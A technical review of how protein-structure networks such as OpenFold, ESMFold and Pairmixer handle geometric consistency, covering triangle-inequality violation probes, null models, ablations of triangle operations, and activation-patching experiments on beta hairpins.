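The distances in the final structure never violate the triangle inequality. A probe that decoded them perfectly would therefore produce no violations at any depth, and every violation includes at least one decoded distance that differs from the final one. The pair vectors may hold conflicting distances, or the probe may decode them incorrectly, and the violation count alone can't distinguish these two causes.

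### Two peaks over 48 blocks

The normalised mean violation rose to a peak at blocks 6 to 10, fell to a trough at blocks 20 to 22, rose to a second peak at blocks 30 to 34, and then declined. The distances therefore did not become steadily more consistent from block to block. All four probes showed this sequence, though at slightly different blocks.

Khire and colleagues tested whether these turning points were more than noise. A candidate peak had to exceed each of the five blocks before it and the five after it, which rules out the first and last five blocks. The trend also had to rise before the peak and fall after it. They then used paired t-tests to compare each protein's value at the peak with its average over the preceding five blocks and with its average over the following five. A peak had to pass both tests, and a trough had to pass the same tests with the direction reversed.

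They ran these tests for all triangles together and for 12 subgroups defined by size, area, largest angle and how close the triangle is to a straight line. With four probes, 38 eligible blocks, two directions and these 13 groups, there were 3,952 hypotheses for each measure. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to 5%.

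For all triangles together, all 14 candidate turning points in the normalised mean survived, compared with 10 of 13 in the violation fraction. The 14 include two additional turning points for the shared linear probe, at blocks 36 and 40, so that probe's late decline is not smooth.

A turning point that survives the correction recurs across proteins, but it can still be small. With 552 proteins, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation gives a t-value of 4.7, which would survive even a much stricter correction.

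The pattern was much weaker with XGBoost, the nonlinear probe, whose violations rose only modestly between blocks 20 and 30. The second rise in violations with the linear probes may therefore be partly due to the distances becoming harder to decode linearly. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because violations rose and R² fell for every probe, including XGBoost, between blocks 25 and 30.

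### Why an uninformative probe finds few violations

The first rise could occur even if the geometry in the pair vectors never got worse. A probe that predicted 16 Å for every pair would produce no violations, because every triangle would be equilateral. A least-squares probe with little information behaves somewhat like this because its predictions shrink towards the mean.

Suppose the true sides are 4, 5 and 8 Å, and the probe shifts each one halfway towards 16 Å, predicting 10, 10.5 and 12 Å. The sum of the two shorter sides then exceeds the longest by 8.5 Å instead of 1 Å, so it would take a much larger additional error to produce a violation.

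As the pair vectors gain information, the predictions spread out and this safety margin shrinks, while the errors on individual distances may still be large. The shared linear probe had an R² of only 0.50 after block 0, so this effect could account for some of the rise in violations to the first peak. Violations would fall again later as the errors shrink, so a rise and fall doesn't require a mechanism that checks triangles.

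### Shuffling the probe's errors

Khire and colleagues built two null models to find out how many violations the probe's errors would produce by chance. These models are artificial distance tables whose errors are the same size as the real ones but arranged at random.

The researchers calculated each pair's error by subtracting its final distance from its decoded distance. They sorted the pairs into ten bins by final distance, so that an error typical of residues 50 Å apart could not be assigned to residues 4 Å apart. Null A replaces each error with a random draw from a normal distribution that has the mean and standard deviation of the errors in its bin. Null B keeps the actual errors but shuffles them among the pairs in each bin. For each null, they added the new errors to the final distances and counted violations again.

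An invented example shows what shuffling does. Residues 60 and 61 are neighbours in the chain, and the probe overestimates the distance from residue 10 to each of them by 3 Å. Shuffling then gives one of these pairs an error of −3 Å from elsewhere in the bin:

| | 10 to 60 | 10 to 61 | 60 to 61 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final structure | 20 Å | 21 Å | 3.8 Å | 0 |
| Decoded | 23 Å | 24 Å | 3.8 Å | 0 |
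| Shuffled | 17 Å | 24 Å | 3.8 Å | 3.2 Å |

The errors in the last two rows are equally large, but only the shuffled ones conflict.

At every block and for every probe, the real decoded distances had far fewer violations than either null. Independent noise in the probe should have produced roughly as many violations as the nulls, so the errors on the three sides of a triangle tend to fit together, as in the second row. This is good evidence that the decoded distances describe a fairly coherent shape even where they are inaccurate, which supports using them to measure consistency.

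The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of bins. In a wide bin, a probe may overestimate the shorter distances and underestimate the longer ones, and shuffling destroys that pattern too. Khire and colleagues repeated Null B for the shared linear probe with 5 bins, 20 bins, and the original 10 bins subdivided by sequence separation. The gap narrowed with finer bins but did not disappear.

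This coherence could arise without triangle updates. Residues 60 and 61 have similar surroundings, so their pair vectors with residue 10 are probably similar, and a probe will tend to make similar errors on both. Even the finest version of the null breaks up this smoothness along the chain. A null that moved whole patches of neighbouring errors together would preserve it, and any remaining gap would be better evidence that triangle updates contribute to the coherence.

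### The nulls follow the same trend

Violations in the nulls rise and fall over the 48 blocks much as the real ones do. Shuffling removes any coordination between the errors on a triangle's three sides, so the trend in the nulls can come only from changes in the size and distribution of the errors. The trend in the real violations may have the same cause.

Suppose the real score falls from 0.010 to 0.005 between two blocks, while the null score falls from 0.030 to 0.015. Both scores have halved, so the real score is still a third of the null score. The distances have become more accurate, but the remaining errors are no more consistent with each other than before. If the null score had stayed at 0.030, the drop in the real score would have come from the errors becoming more consistent with each other.

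Khire and colleagues acknowledge that the shared trend makes it unclear whether the network is specifically refining the geometry, and they leave causal tests to later work. The two trends are similar but not identical, so triangle repair could still contribute. Testing for peaks and troughs in the ratio of real to null violations, rather than in the raw score, would show whether any of the pattern remains after accounting for error size.

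### Fitting the distances into three dimensions

A distance table can satisfy every triangle inequality and still not correspond to any possible structure, so Khire and colleagues also tracked their two stricter checks from multidimensional scaling over the 48 blocks. The first is the top three eigenvalues' share of the sum of all positive eigenvalues. The second is stress, the relative mismatch between decoded and reconstructed distances.

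The eigenvalue share is far more sensitive to scattered errors than stress is. For a compact protein of 100 residues with a root-mean-square distance of 18 Å, the three positive eigenvalues computed from the exact distances add up to 16,200 Å². Independent errors of 2 Å in every distance would make some of the remaining eigenvalues, which should be zero, positive and others negative. By a standard estimate for random matrices, the new positive ones would add up to about 15,000 Å². The share of the top three would drop to about half, but stress would be only about 2/18, or 11%. The reconstruction would still be good, because independent errors largely cancel.

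A low eigenvalue share therefore doesn't mean the overall fold is wrong. Both diagnostics, like the violation counts, depend on the size of the probe's errors, but Khire and colleagues compared only the triangle measures with the nulls. Calculating stress for the shuffled tables would show whether the decoded distances fit into three dimensions better than expected from their accuracy alone.

Predicted distances for small molecules can be accurate on average and still fail a strict geometric test. *Molecule3D* (2021), a benchmark for predicting the shapes of small molecules, compares two versions of the same network, one predicting distances and the other coordinates. With a random split of the data, the distance version had the lower mean error on the test molecules, 0.483 compared with 0.571. Yet only 1.69% of its distance tables could describe points in a space of any dimension, and only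 0.03% could describe points in three dimensions. Every table from the coordinate version was valid because its distances were calculated from the predicted coordinates.

That criterion is strict, since a tiny error in a single distance usually produces a negative eigenvalue. The predicted shapes could still have been useful despite the low percentages. A continuous measure such as stress is more informative.

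Stress can also fall without any operation that compares distances. *DeepConf* (2026) describes a network that reconstructs molecules from scanning tunnelling microscope images. The network predicts each distance independently, so contradictions are inevitable, but they decrease as training makes the predictions more accurate. Its average stress on synthetic peptides is 4%, compared with less than 0.5% for distances taken from known structures. Greater accuracy can therefore bring greater consistency as a side effect, which is the same difficulty that the nulls reveal in OpenFold.

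A network's design can guarantee that its output distances satisfy the triangle inequality. *Generating valid Euclidean distance matrices* (2019) has a network output a symmetric matrix, converts it into a Gram matrix without negative eigenvalues, and calculates the distances from the Gram matrix. A training loss pushes the Gram matrix's rank towards the desired number of dimensions. Neither OpenFold's trunk nor the probes include such a step.

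### Few violations without triangle updates

Chiarantoni, Serra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Entangled Polymers with a Distance-Based Variational Autoencoder*, counted violations in a very different network, which compresses the distance table of a simulated polyethylene chain into a short code and then reconstructs the table. The network uses convolutions and ordinary attention, with no triangle updates, and its training loss does not penalize violations because checking every triangle would have taken too much computation. Even so, the reconstructed tables violated the inequality in only about 2% of cases.

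Whether 2% is small depends on what it is a percentage of. Chiarantoni and colleagues divide the sum of two sides by the third and look for values below 1. If they did this for each choice of the third side in every triangle, 2% of the values would correspond to about 6% of the triangles.

The task was also much easier than OpenFold's, because the network received a complete and valid distance table as input, and the tables came from its own training set. The result therefore isn't a baseline for protein prediction, but it shows that a low violation rate on its own is not evidence that a network is using triangle updates.

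The polymer study also illustrates how weakly the triangle inequality constrains a structure. When Chiarantoni and colleagues turned the tables into coordinates, the chains often had overlapping atoms, sharp bends or unnaturally straight stretches, which they had to correct by minimising each structure's energy.

*Freeprotmap* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a fast predictor of protein distance maps that uses triangle attention specifically to incorporate the triangle inequality, but it doesn't count violations. On newly released proteins, the predictor had a mean error of 2.32 Å and predicted distances more accurately than ESMFold. The reported metrics cover error size and R², and none of them measures whether the predicted distances satisfy the triangle inequality.

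### Proteins with more than one shape

A violation may also arise because the distogram represents several valid structures at once. Li, Zhu and Song (2026), in *Predicting the alternative conformation of a known protein structure*, examined AlphaFold2's distograms for 20 proteins that each have two known structures. In 12 of the proteins, hundreds of residue pairs had predicted distance distributions with more than one peak. The team separated the peaks and used them to model the structure AlphaFold2 had not favoured. On average, 73% of the signals they selected were correct.

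A probe that outputs one number per pair can't represent a distance distribution with two peaks. If a pair is 12 Å apart in one structure and 20 Å apart in the other, the probe might decode 16 Å, which matches neither. Khire and colleagues also score each probe against a single final structure, so they count any remaining trace of the alternative as error.

Li and colleagues turned recycling off because they expected it to push the network towards one structure. Khire and colleagues also turned it off, which may leave more conflicting distances than in normal use. If violations fell with recycling on, the network might be repairing inconsistent triangles, or it might be converging on one of two consistent structures.

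Counting violations directly in the distogram would require no probe at the last block and would preserve the separate peaks. However, AlphaFold2's distogram has 64 bins between 2 and 22 Å, and the last bin covers all longer distances. A compact protein of 100 residues can be about 35 Å across, so many of its triangles have a side too long for the distogram to specify, a limit that the probes in OpenFold don't have.

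A correct prediction for a disordered protein, which has no fixed shape, can fail the three-dimensional test. *AlphaFold prediction of structural ensembles of disordered proteins* reports that AlphaFold can predict average distances over the many shapes such a protein takes. These averages need not fit any single structure. For example, if five residues exchanged places freely, all ten of their average distances would be equal, but five points in three-dimensional space cannot all be equally far apart. Khire and colleagues probably avoided most cases like this, because they kept only proteins that OpenFold predicts well.

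### The "match and correct" hypothesis

Khire and colleagues propose that OpenFold repeats a two-step process they call "match and correct". Operations on the alignment first retrieve and update evolutionary information, then operations on the pair representation refine the geometry. If so, the two declines in violations would be two rounds of correction.

The evidence is that violations rise over roughly the same blocks where removing part of the alignment processing sharply reduces the accuracy of the final structure. Plausibly, new information about individual pairs enters at these blocks, and the network has not yet made it consistent with the other distances.

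Lu and colleagues also describe two stages in OpenFold, but they divide the trunk differently, with chemical information entering the pair representation early and geometry building up late. Khire and colleagues agree that the late blocks refine geometry, but they also describe an earlier round of refinement and say that consistency worsens between the two.

They suggest that the feed-forward network for pairs and the triangle mechanisms drive the improvement in two phases, and they link the feed-forward network to the first decline. That decline is harder to explain as a correction of triangles, because the feed-forward network can't compare a triangle's three sides itself. It could use information that triangle updates had already gathered from other pairs, or it could make each distance easier for the probe to read.

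The measurements are also too coarse to identify the operation responsible. Khire and colleagues saved the pair vectors once per block, after the alignment operations, the triangle updates and the feed-forward network had all run, so a cycle of matching and correcting within every block would not show up in their curves. Saving the vectors immediately before and after each triangle update, and decoding both with the same probe, would show whether the update reduces violations.

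If the main trunk of ESMFold or Boltz-1, which runs without an alignment, also showed the two peaks, repeated access to an alignment could not be their cause. Khire and colleagues suggest ESMFold and Boltz-2 for this comparison. Testing proteins that OpenFold predicts badly would be just as useful, because it isn't known whether their decoded distances stay inconsistent to the last block or become consistent but describe a wrong structure.

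## Removing triangle operations from the network

Researchers have removed triangle operations both by training new networks without them and by skipping them in trained networks. The results mean different things in the two cases:

| | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the operation | Other parts can replace it | Other parts could not replace it within that training budget |
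| Skipped after training | The network did not depend on it for these proteins | The network depended on it, or later blocks failed on unfamiliar inputs |

Neither design shows what the operation does when it is present.

### One triangle operation or two

The first evidence came from the AlphaFold2 paper, in which Jumper and colleagues remark that networks with only triangle attention or only triangle multiplication produced highly accurate structures, although combining the two worked better. Their main ablation study is less informative about triangles, because the closest variant removed the triangle updates, the pair bias and the gating all at once and used axial attention instead. That variant was less accurate than the full network, but any of the three changes could be responsible. Its axial attention also still moves information between pairs that share a residue.

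*Pairmixer*, which Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues built from Boltz-1, removes more. It has no triangle attention in the alignment module or the main trunk, and no attention between residues in the trunk. Each trunk block contains only two triangle multiplications and the feed-forward network for pairs, and the single representation reaches the diffusion module unchanged.

They trained Pairmixer and a standard Pairformer on the same data, with 12, 24 and 48 blocks. They also trained a network they call the Transformer, which keeps attention between residues but never updates the pair representation in the trunk. These are the results for the 48-block networks:

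| | Pairformer | Pairmixer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lDDT | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Mean lDDT without recycling | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Acceptable protein–protein interfaces | 64% | 63% | 53% |
| Acceptable antibody–antigen interfaces | 23% | 23% | 8% |
| Mean lDDT on RNA | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Training cost in GPU-days | 421 | 269 | 232 |

(An acceptable interface has a DockQ above 0.23. DockQ measures how well a prediction places two chains against each other.)

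The main test set has 533 structures with at most 40% sequence identity to the training data, and the lDDT and protein–protein scores are for the best of five samples. The two leading networks also do well and badly on the same structures. Their lDDT scores differ by less than 0.05 in 89% of cases, and Pairmixer has the higher score in 44.9%. The paper's figure of 34% less training compute matches the first phase, which took 192 GPU-days instead of 290. Over both phases, the reduction is about 36%.

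Pairmixer did worse on complexes from CASP15, the 2022 round of the blind test. It predicted 52% of the interfaces acceptably well, compared with 64% for the Pairformer, and it also did worse at the two smaller sizes. There were only 14 complexes, so a few hard cases could explain the gap. But if removing triangle attention does reduce accuracy, an average over whole structures would most easily hide the loss at interfaces.

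### How long the network trains

Triangle attention looked much more important in a shorter experiment. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time from a 12-block Pairformer and trained each version on 3 million samples, less than half the usual number. Removing either triangle operation lowered mean lDDT from 0.74 to 0.70, while removing attention between residues lowered it only to 0.73.

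With the full 6.8 million samples, the 12-block Pairmixer reached 0.73 and the Pairformer 0.74. More training therefore removed most of the apparent need for triangle attention, which suggests that it mainly helps the network learn faster.

Triangle multiplication might be just as replaceable. The title of Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues' paper says that triangle multiplication is all you need, but they report no full-length run with triangle attention alone, so they haven't shown that multiplication is the more important of the two. In the short experiment, removing it lowered lDDT by the same 0.04, and by slightly more on interfaces. *Navigating committor landscape of biomolecules with a general pairwise interaction model* (2026) makes the opposite choice for a different task, predicting which of two states a molecule will reach first. It simplifies the Pairformer by relying on triangle attention,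 on the grounds that triangle multiplication adds only a few percentage points of accuracy and requires substantial computation. It also argues that triangle attention embodies the same triangle inequality, which repeats the designers' intuition without testing it.

The exact form of triangle attention may not matter much either. *SeedFold* (2025) replaces softmax attention with linear versions that need less compute and finds about the same accuracy on most tasks. A gated linear version does better than the original on complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA.

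OpenFold3, a large open project to reproduce AlphaFold3, still uses both triangle operations. The component tests in *TurboPairFormer* measure how much time each operation's faster code saves per training step, but not how removing the operation affects accuracy.

### Replacing triangle multiplication with something simpler

Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues also replaced Pairmixer's triangle multiplication with simpler ways of mixing information between pairs. Triangle multiplication in both directions gave a mean lDDT of 0.71 in this experiment, and one direction alone gave 0.70. Average pooling, which adds the mean of each row and column back to every pair in it, gave 0.69. A Fourier transform along the rows and columns gave 0.66.

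Pooling worked surprisingly well, losing only 0.02 in lDDT. It gives each pair (i, j) the average of the pairs that involve i and the average of the pairs that involve j, but it cannot match the edge from i to k with the edge from j to k, which is the purpose of a triangle update. Accuracy fell more for interfaces, where the share with a DockQ above 0.49 dropped from 42% to 35%.

This suggests that much of the accuracy in these small networks came from simply moving information between pairs, and less from comparing the sides of triangles. The gap might widen in a fully trained network. If the alignment module kept its own triangle multiplications, some comparison of triangle sides could also have happened there.

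Triangle multiplication has a clearer advantage on a toy task that requires looking at triples. The network receives 16 numbers and has to decide whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 64. With around 1,000 parameters, ordinary attention consistently did worse than both triangle multiplication and a three-way form of attention. Triangle multiplication did best when the networks had few layers, which fits the theoretical results on one-layer attention.

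### What the Transformer lacks

Pairmixer has a better lDDT than the Transformer on 93.7% of test complexes, but a better RMSD (the root-mean-square distance between predicted and true atoms after superposition) on only 74.7%. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pair representation helps most with local, pairwise accuracy. These win rates are weak evidence for that, because RMSD is a noisier measure. One badly placed domain can dominate it, and the winner then depends partly on luck. Comparing average differences, scaled by how much each measure varies, would be fairer.

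The result reverses on RNA, where the Transformer does slightly better. The RNA set has only 27 structures. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the small amount of RNA in the training data. A simpler network may overfit less when examples are scarce.

The Transformer still has a pair representation, which it receives from the alignment module and uses to bias attention in every block. At the end of the trunk, it adds projections of the two residue vectors to each pair vector. It does not otherwise update the pair vectors in the trunk, so it lacks both triangle multiplication and the feed-forward network for pairs. Its lower accuracy shows that these are valuable together, but not how much of the drop in accuracy comes from removing triangle multiplication.

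Recycling partly makes up for the loss. With ten recycles, the Transformer's lDDT rises by 0.08, compared with 0.04 for Pairmixer. A likely reason is that each recycle sends the pair representation through the alignment module again, so the Transformer can update it again.

All three networks have a distogram head, which puts 74% of pairs in the correct distance bin for the Pairformer, 73% for Pairmixer and 72% for the Transformer. For contacts between residues far apart in the sequence, precision among the top L predictions, where L is the sequence length, is 0.73, 0.73 and 0.70, respectively. The Transformer therefore predicts individual distances almost as well as the others, but its structures are much worse.

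One explanation is that its distances fit together less well, as the designers of triangle updates would expect. But there are others:

- Most pairs in a large complex are far apart. If the last bin covers everything beyond 22 Å, as in AlphaFold2, all three networks get many easy pairs right. lDDT counts only pairs that are close together in the true structure, with tolerances as tight as 0.5 Å.
- The diffusion module uses the full pair vectors and the single representation. The Transformer's may be worse in ways that a distogram doesn't measure, such as the orientation of residues.

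### Folding without a pair representation

*MiniFold* (Wohlwend et al., 2025) simplifies ESMFold in a similar way to Pairmixer. Its trunk relies on triangle multiplication, and it uses the same ESM-2 language model as ESMFold with a lighter structure module. MiniFold is competitive with ESMFold on the CAMEO and CASP benchmarks, and both training and prediction are up to 20 times faster. Some of this speedup comes from new GPU code, so removing triangle attention does not account for all of it.

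*SimpleFold* has no pair representation and no triangle updates. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, start from random atom positions and use ordinary transformer blocks to move the atoms step by step towards a structure. The network gets its information about the sequence from ESM-2, as ESMFold does. These are its mean TM-scores on 183 proteins from CAMEO and 70 from CASP14:

| | CAMEO | CASP14 |
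|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |

The largest SimpleFold is slightly worse than ESMFold on CAMEO and slightly better on CASP14, although both have a median of 0.792 on CASP14. AlphaFold2 scores much higher than either on CASP14, but it uses alignments and they do not, so the gap is weak evidence about triangle updates.

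SimpleFold is good evidence that a network can predict structures well without triangle updates, but it isn't a controlled comparison with ESMFold, because the training objective, size and data all differ. Nearly all of SimpleFold's roughly 9 million training structures are predictions made by AlphaFold2 and ESMFold, which both use triangle updates. Training it only on the 160,000 or so experimental structures in its data would show how much it depends on those predictions.

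SimpleFold's input at every step also includes a position for each atom, so the distances between atoms are consistent from the start. A trunk that works on pair vectors has no coordinates on its first pass until the structure module runs. SimpleFold's success therefore doesn't show that a pair representation would stay consistent without triangle updates.

### Adding triangle updates to a design network

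In *Consistent Synthetic Sequences Unlock Structural Diversity*, Reidenbach, Cao and colleagues (2025) added triangle operations to a network rather than removing them. Their network, Proteina-Atomistica, generates a new protein's sequence and the positions of all its atoms together. The standard version uses a pair representation to bias attention but has no triangle layers. A second version applies triangle multiplication to the pair representation after every five transformer layers, for a total of three updates, which adds about 4 million parameters to the original 222 million.

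They generated 100 proteins at each of eight lengths from 50 to 400 residues. A protein counts as co-designable if the structure ESMFold predicts from the generated sequence is within 2 Å of the generated structure. Diversity is the number of structural clusters among the co-designable proteins.

| | Co-designable | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Proteina-Atomistica, balanced settings | 83.1% | 321 |
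| With triangle updates | 87.6% | 396 |
| La-Proteina, settings for co-designability | 76.0% | 308 |
| With triangle updates | 84.8% | 161 |

The improvement in Proteina-Atomistica is impressive for only three triangle updates. The version with triangle updates had also trained only on proteins of up to 256 residues, while the standard version had extra training on proteins of up to 400. However, the two versions used different sampling settings, which trade co-designability against diversity. The settings are unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the standard version gets only 333 clusters even with the settings chosen for diversity, compared with 396 for the version with triangle updates.

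In La-Proteina, a related network that represents side chains indirectly, triangle updates raised co-designability but roughly halved the number of clusters. With settings chosen for diversity, the number of clusters fell from 314 to 268. Triangle updates seem to make the generated structures easier for ESMFold to reproduce, but not always more varied. ESMFold also has triangle updates, so it might be biased towards structures from a network that has them.

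### Masking terms in a trained network

The second design keeps a trained network and removes part of its computation. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues did this with Pairmixer by multiplying each term in the sum over third residues by two masks, one for each edge:

tᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ ⊙ bⱼₖ · Mᵢₖ Mⱼₖ

Each mask M is 1 or 0, so a term remains only if the masks for both edges are 1. Accuracy started to fall rapidly once more than 25% of the masks were randomly set to 0. At 25%, about 56% of the terms remain (0.75²), and at 75%, only about 6% do.

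By contrast, accuracy hardly changed when the researchers chose the masks by size, ranking the pair vectors that start at each residue by length and dropping the shortest 75%. They conclude that triangle multiplication, like attention, picks out a small set of important interactions, even though its formula adds up all of them.

The strength of this conclusion depends on where they measured the length. If they used the projected vectors a and b, dropping the short ones would be harmless almost by definition, because short vectors contribute little to the sum. If they used the pair vectors before normalisation, we learn more about the network from the result. Normalisation removes most of the difference in length before the projections, so a short pair vector could still produce a large term. In that case, something in training must have made the short ones unimportant.

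In either case, the test doesn't show which pairs survive. They could be contacts, which would fit the shared-neighbour calculation, or pairs between chains, or something unrelated to distance. Comparing the lengths with the distances in the predicted structure would be a simple way to find out.

A third test kept only edges between residues at most B places apart in the input. Accuracy began to fall at B = 512 and fell substantially at B = 256. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that triangle multiplication processes long-range interactions.

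"Long-range" here refers to position in the input, not distance in space. With B = 256, the mask affects only inputs of more than 257 residues. In a complex, the chains follow one another in a single list, so two residues in contact across an interface can be hundreds of places apart. If they are more than 512 places apart, no third residue is within 256 places of both, and triangle multiplication receives no terms for that pair. The test therefore shows that large complexes need these updates for pairs far apart in the list, but not that small proteins need triangles with long sides.

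### Skipping components block by block in OpenFold

Khire and colleagues skipped whole components in trained OpenFold, leaving out each skipped component's update to the existing vectors while running the rest of the network as usual. They tested the feed-forward networks for pairs and for the alignment, and the triangle mechanisms (triangle multiplication and both kinds of triangle attention together).

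The forward series skips a component in block 0, then in blocks 0 and 1, and so on through all 48 blocks. The reverse series, which gave the earlier result for the alignment network, starts at block 47 and works backwards. With three components, two directions and 48 steps, each of the 552 proteins went through 288 altered runs, all without recycling. The score was the TM-score of the predicted structure against the experimental one.

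| Component | Series | Where accuracy falls sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network for pairs | Forward | Between blocks 10 and 20, by about 0.7 |
| Triangle mechanisms | Forward | Around block 30 |
| Feed-forward network for the alignment | Reverse | In the middle blocks |

A fall of 0.7 leaves a mean TM-score of at most 0.3, so the network has failed completely.

The late, sudden drop in accuracy implies that OpenFold can do without the triangle mechanisms in more than half of its blocks, although the triangle updates in its separate alignment stack still run. Skipping all the mechanisms together can't show whether multiplication or attention matters more. But the earlier finding that trained OpenFold hardly needs triangle attention for most proteins suggests that multiplication accounts for most of the drop.

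Khire and colleagues connect the first two falls with the two declines in triangle violations, which occur between roughly blocks 8 and 21 and after about block 32. This connection has several problems.

A sharp fall at block 30 may reflect how many working blocks remain rather than a special role for block 30. If any 18 blocks with working triangle mechanisms are enough, wherever they are, the forward series would fall at block 30, because skipping blocks 0 to 30 leaves only 17. The reverse series would fall at block 17, where the same number remain. If block 30 itself were essential, both series would fall there. Comparing the two directions is therefore more informative than either one alone, but Khire and colleagues base their argument about the triangle mechanisms on the forward series only.

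The forward series also tests the wrong blocks for the second decline. When accuracy falls at block 30, the triangle mechanisms in blocks 31 to 47, where the violations decline, are still running. The fall shows that these later mechanisms can't make up for the loss of the earlier ones. Testing whether the later ones matter requires skipping them and leaving the earlier ones in place, as the reverse series does.

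Some agreement between the curves would be expected by chance. The two declines together cover about 28 of the 48 blocks, so a drop in accuracy at a randomly chosen block would fall within one of them more than half the time.

Finally, unfamiliar inputs are a problem in all of these series. The feed-forward network for pairs may be essential between blocks 10 and 20, or the later blocks may fail because the vectors they receive have the wrong size or direction. Replacing each skipped update with its average over many proteins can reduce this problem, since the average keeps the typical size but removes what is specific to the protein. Another option is to train the altered network briefly. If accuracy then recovered, unfamiliar inputs would be the better explanation.

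### Accuracy and consistency after removal

None of these experiments counted triangle violations after removing the triangle operations. Khire and colleagues had the altered networks and a method for counting violations, but they scored the altered runs only by TM-score, which doesn't directly show whether the pair vectors are inconsistent.

The networks that Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues trained would suit this test because their distograms are about equally accurate and make a probe unnecessary. A researcher could compute the mean distance for each pair and count violations among triangles whose sides are all short enough for the distogram to resolve. If the Transformer had many more violations than Pairmixer, that would support the explanation that its distances fit together less well. The missing feed-forward network could still be the cause, and testing that would require a fourth network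 with this component but no triangle multiplication.

In trained OpenFold, the equivalent test is to skip the triangle mechanisms in one block and decode the distances immediately afterwards. The probe needs retraining on the altered network, since one trained on the original could decode the changed vectors incorrectly and produce false violations. Researchers would also have to compare the number of violations with the number for shuffled errors. If skipping the mechanisms increased the first number more than the second, that would be the first direct evidence that they keep the distances consistent.

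## Patching and steering the pair representation

Skipping a component often leaves the later blocks with vectors unlike any they received in training. *Activation patching* reduces this problem by replacing part of a network's internal state with the state from another run, so the network itself produced every inserted vector. The replaced part can be a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains. In a folding trunk, it can also be the vectors for one stretch of residues. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the vectors while the network runs.

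Lu and colleagues used patching and steering to find out how folding trunks produce a beta hairpin. The first version of their study, from February 2026, covers only ESMFold. The revised version repeats the main experiments on OpenFold and Boltz-1.

### Moving a hairpin into a helical protein

Each experiment needs a *donor* protein that contains a hairpin and a *target* protein that contains two helices joined by a loop. For example, the donor's hairpin might have two strands of seven residues and a loop of four, and the target might have 200 residues, with its loop at residues 57 to 60. A patch then takes four steps:

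1. Run the donor through ESMFold and save its single and pair representations at every block.
2. Line up the two loops, so that the 18 hairpin residues correspond to residues 50 to 67 of the target.
3. Run the target and, at a chosen block, replace its vectors for that region with the donor's. This means 18 vectors in the single representation, or the 18 × 18 = 324 vectors in the pair representation for which both residues lie in the region.
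4. Let the rest of the network run normally and check whether the predicted structure has a hairpin there.

The donors came from a collection of about 80,000 hairpins in experimental structures, and each patch covered 15 to 20 residues. The revised study has about 10,000 patches and 200 targets, half of them helical and half with hairpins. In the hairpin targets, the researchers inserted helices instead.

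The patching experiments used a single pass without recycling, but ESMFold's predictions for proteins of the length tested (100 to 400 residues) can keep changing over several recycles. Patches might therefore succeed less often, or more often, in normal use with recycling on.

When Lu and colleagues replaced both representations at all 48 blocks, about 40% of the patches produced the donor's motif. The rest failed even though the structure module received the donor's vectors for every pair inside the region. The distances inside a hairpin apparently aren't always enough to produce it when the pairs linking it to the rest of the protein still encode helices.

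The measure of success has limits. DSSP assigns strands only where hydrogen bonds are well placed, so some failures may be near misses. But two residues per strand are enough to count as a hairpin, and the test ignores the rest of the structure, which could be broken or have a low pLDDT.

Patches outside ESMFold's trunk were much less effective. Replacing the region's vectors inside ESM-2 or the attention outputs in the structure module rarely produced a hairpin. Even writing the donor's amino acids into the target's sequence worked less often than patching the trunk. In that test, ESM-2 processes the hairpin's sequence inside a helical protein, whereas a trunk patch carries over vectors computed with the hairpin in its original protein.

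The ESM-2 result is puzzling because the trunk's starting single representation comes mostly from ESM-2, and patching that representation at block 0 works fairly often. The ESM-2 patch did leave the target's amino-acid types in place. Lu and colleagues also mention patching 33 layers, but ESMFold's version of ESM-2 has 36. If the last three layers ran unpatched, their attention could have restored some of the target's context.

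### Early residue patches and late pair patches

To find out which blocks matter, the researchers patched one representation at a single block. They used only the donor–target pairs for which full patching had worked, about 2,000 in the first version.

| Patched in ESMFold | Effective blocks | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single representation | 0 to 7 | About 40%, at block 0 |
| Pair representation | From about 25 | About 20%, near block 35 |

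If none of the excluded pairs would have worked, these peaks correspond to about 16% and 8% of all attempts. The selection matters less for comparing blocks, because every block was tested on the same pairs.

Lu and colleagues conclude that folding has two stages. The early blocks first copy chemical information about residues, such as charge, into the pair representation. The late blocks then turn this information into distances and contacts, and at this stage the pair representation largely determines the structure.

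Patching helices into hairpins gave a similar pattern, so the two stages are not specific to hairpins. In OpenFold and Boltz-1, patching the single representation also worked near block 0, with success rates of 40 to 45%, and patching the pair representation had the strongest effect around blocks 30 to 40.

In Boltz-1, however, pair patches worked across nearly the whole trunk. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the Pairformer's lack of seq2pair, which means nothing from the single representation overwrites the patch. Another possible reason, compatible with theirs, is that the alignment module has already supplied most of the distances within a chain. An early Pairformer patch would then insert a nearly complete hairpin, while an early ESMFold patch inserts little geometry.

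Patched pair vectors also change attention between residues. When the researchers patched the pair representation at block 27 in 200 successful cases, attention to contacts found only in the donor rose by up to 400%, while attention to contacts found only in the target fell. Yet disabling pair2seq for ten blocks after the patch reduced hairpin formation by only 10 to 20%. Most of the effect must therefore reach the structure another way, probably through the pair vectors that go directly to the structure module.

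### The pairs around the hairpin

The range of blocks in which pair patches work depends on which pairs the researcher replaces. The standard patch covers only pairs inside the region. Lu and colleagues also tried a *touch* patch, which adds every pair with one residue inside the region and one outside. In a target of 200 residues, this raises the number of replaced vectors from 324 to as many as 6,876. Touch patches remained effective in the later blocks of ESMFold, from about block 25 to 47.

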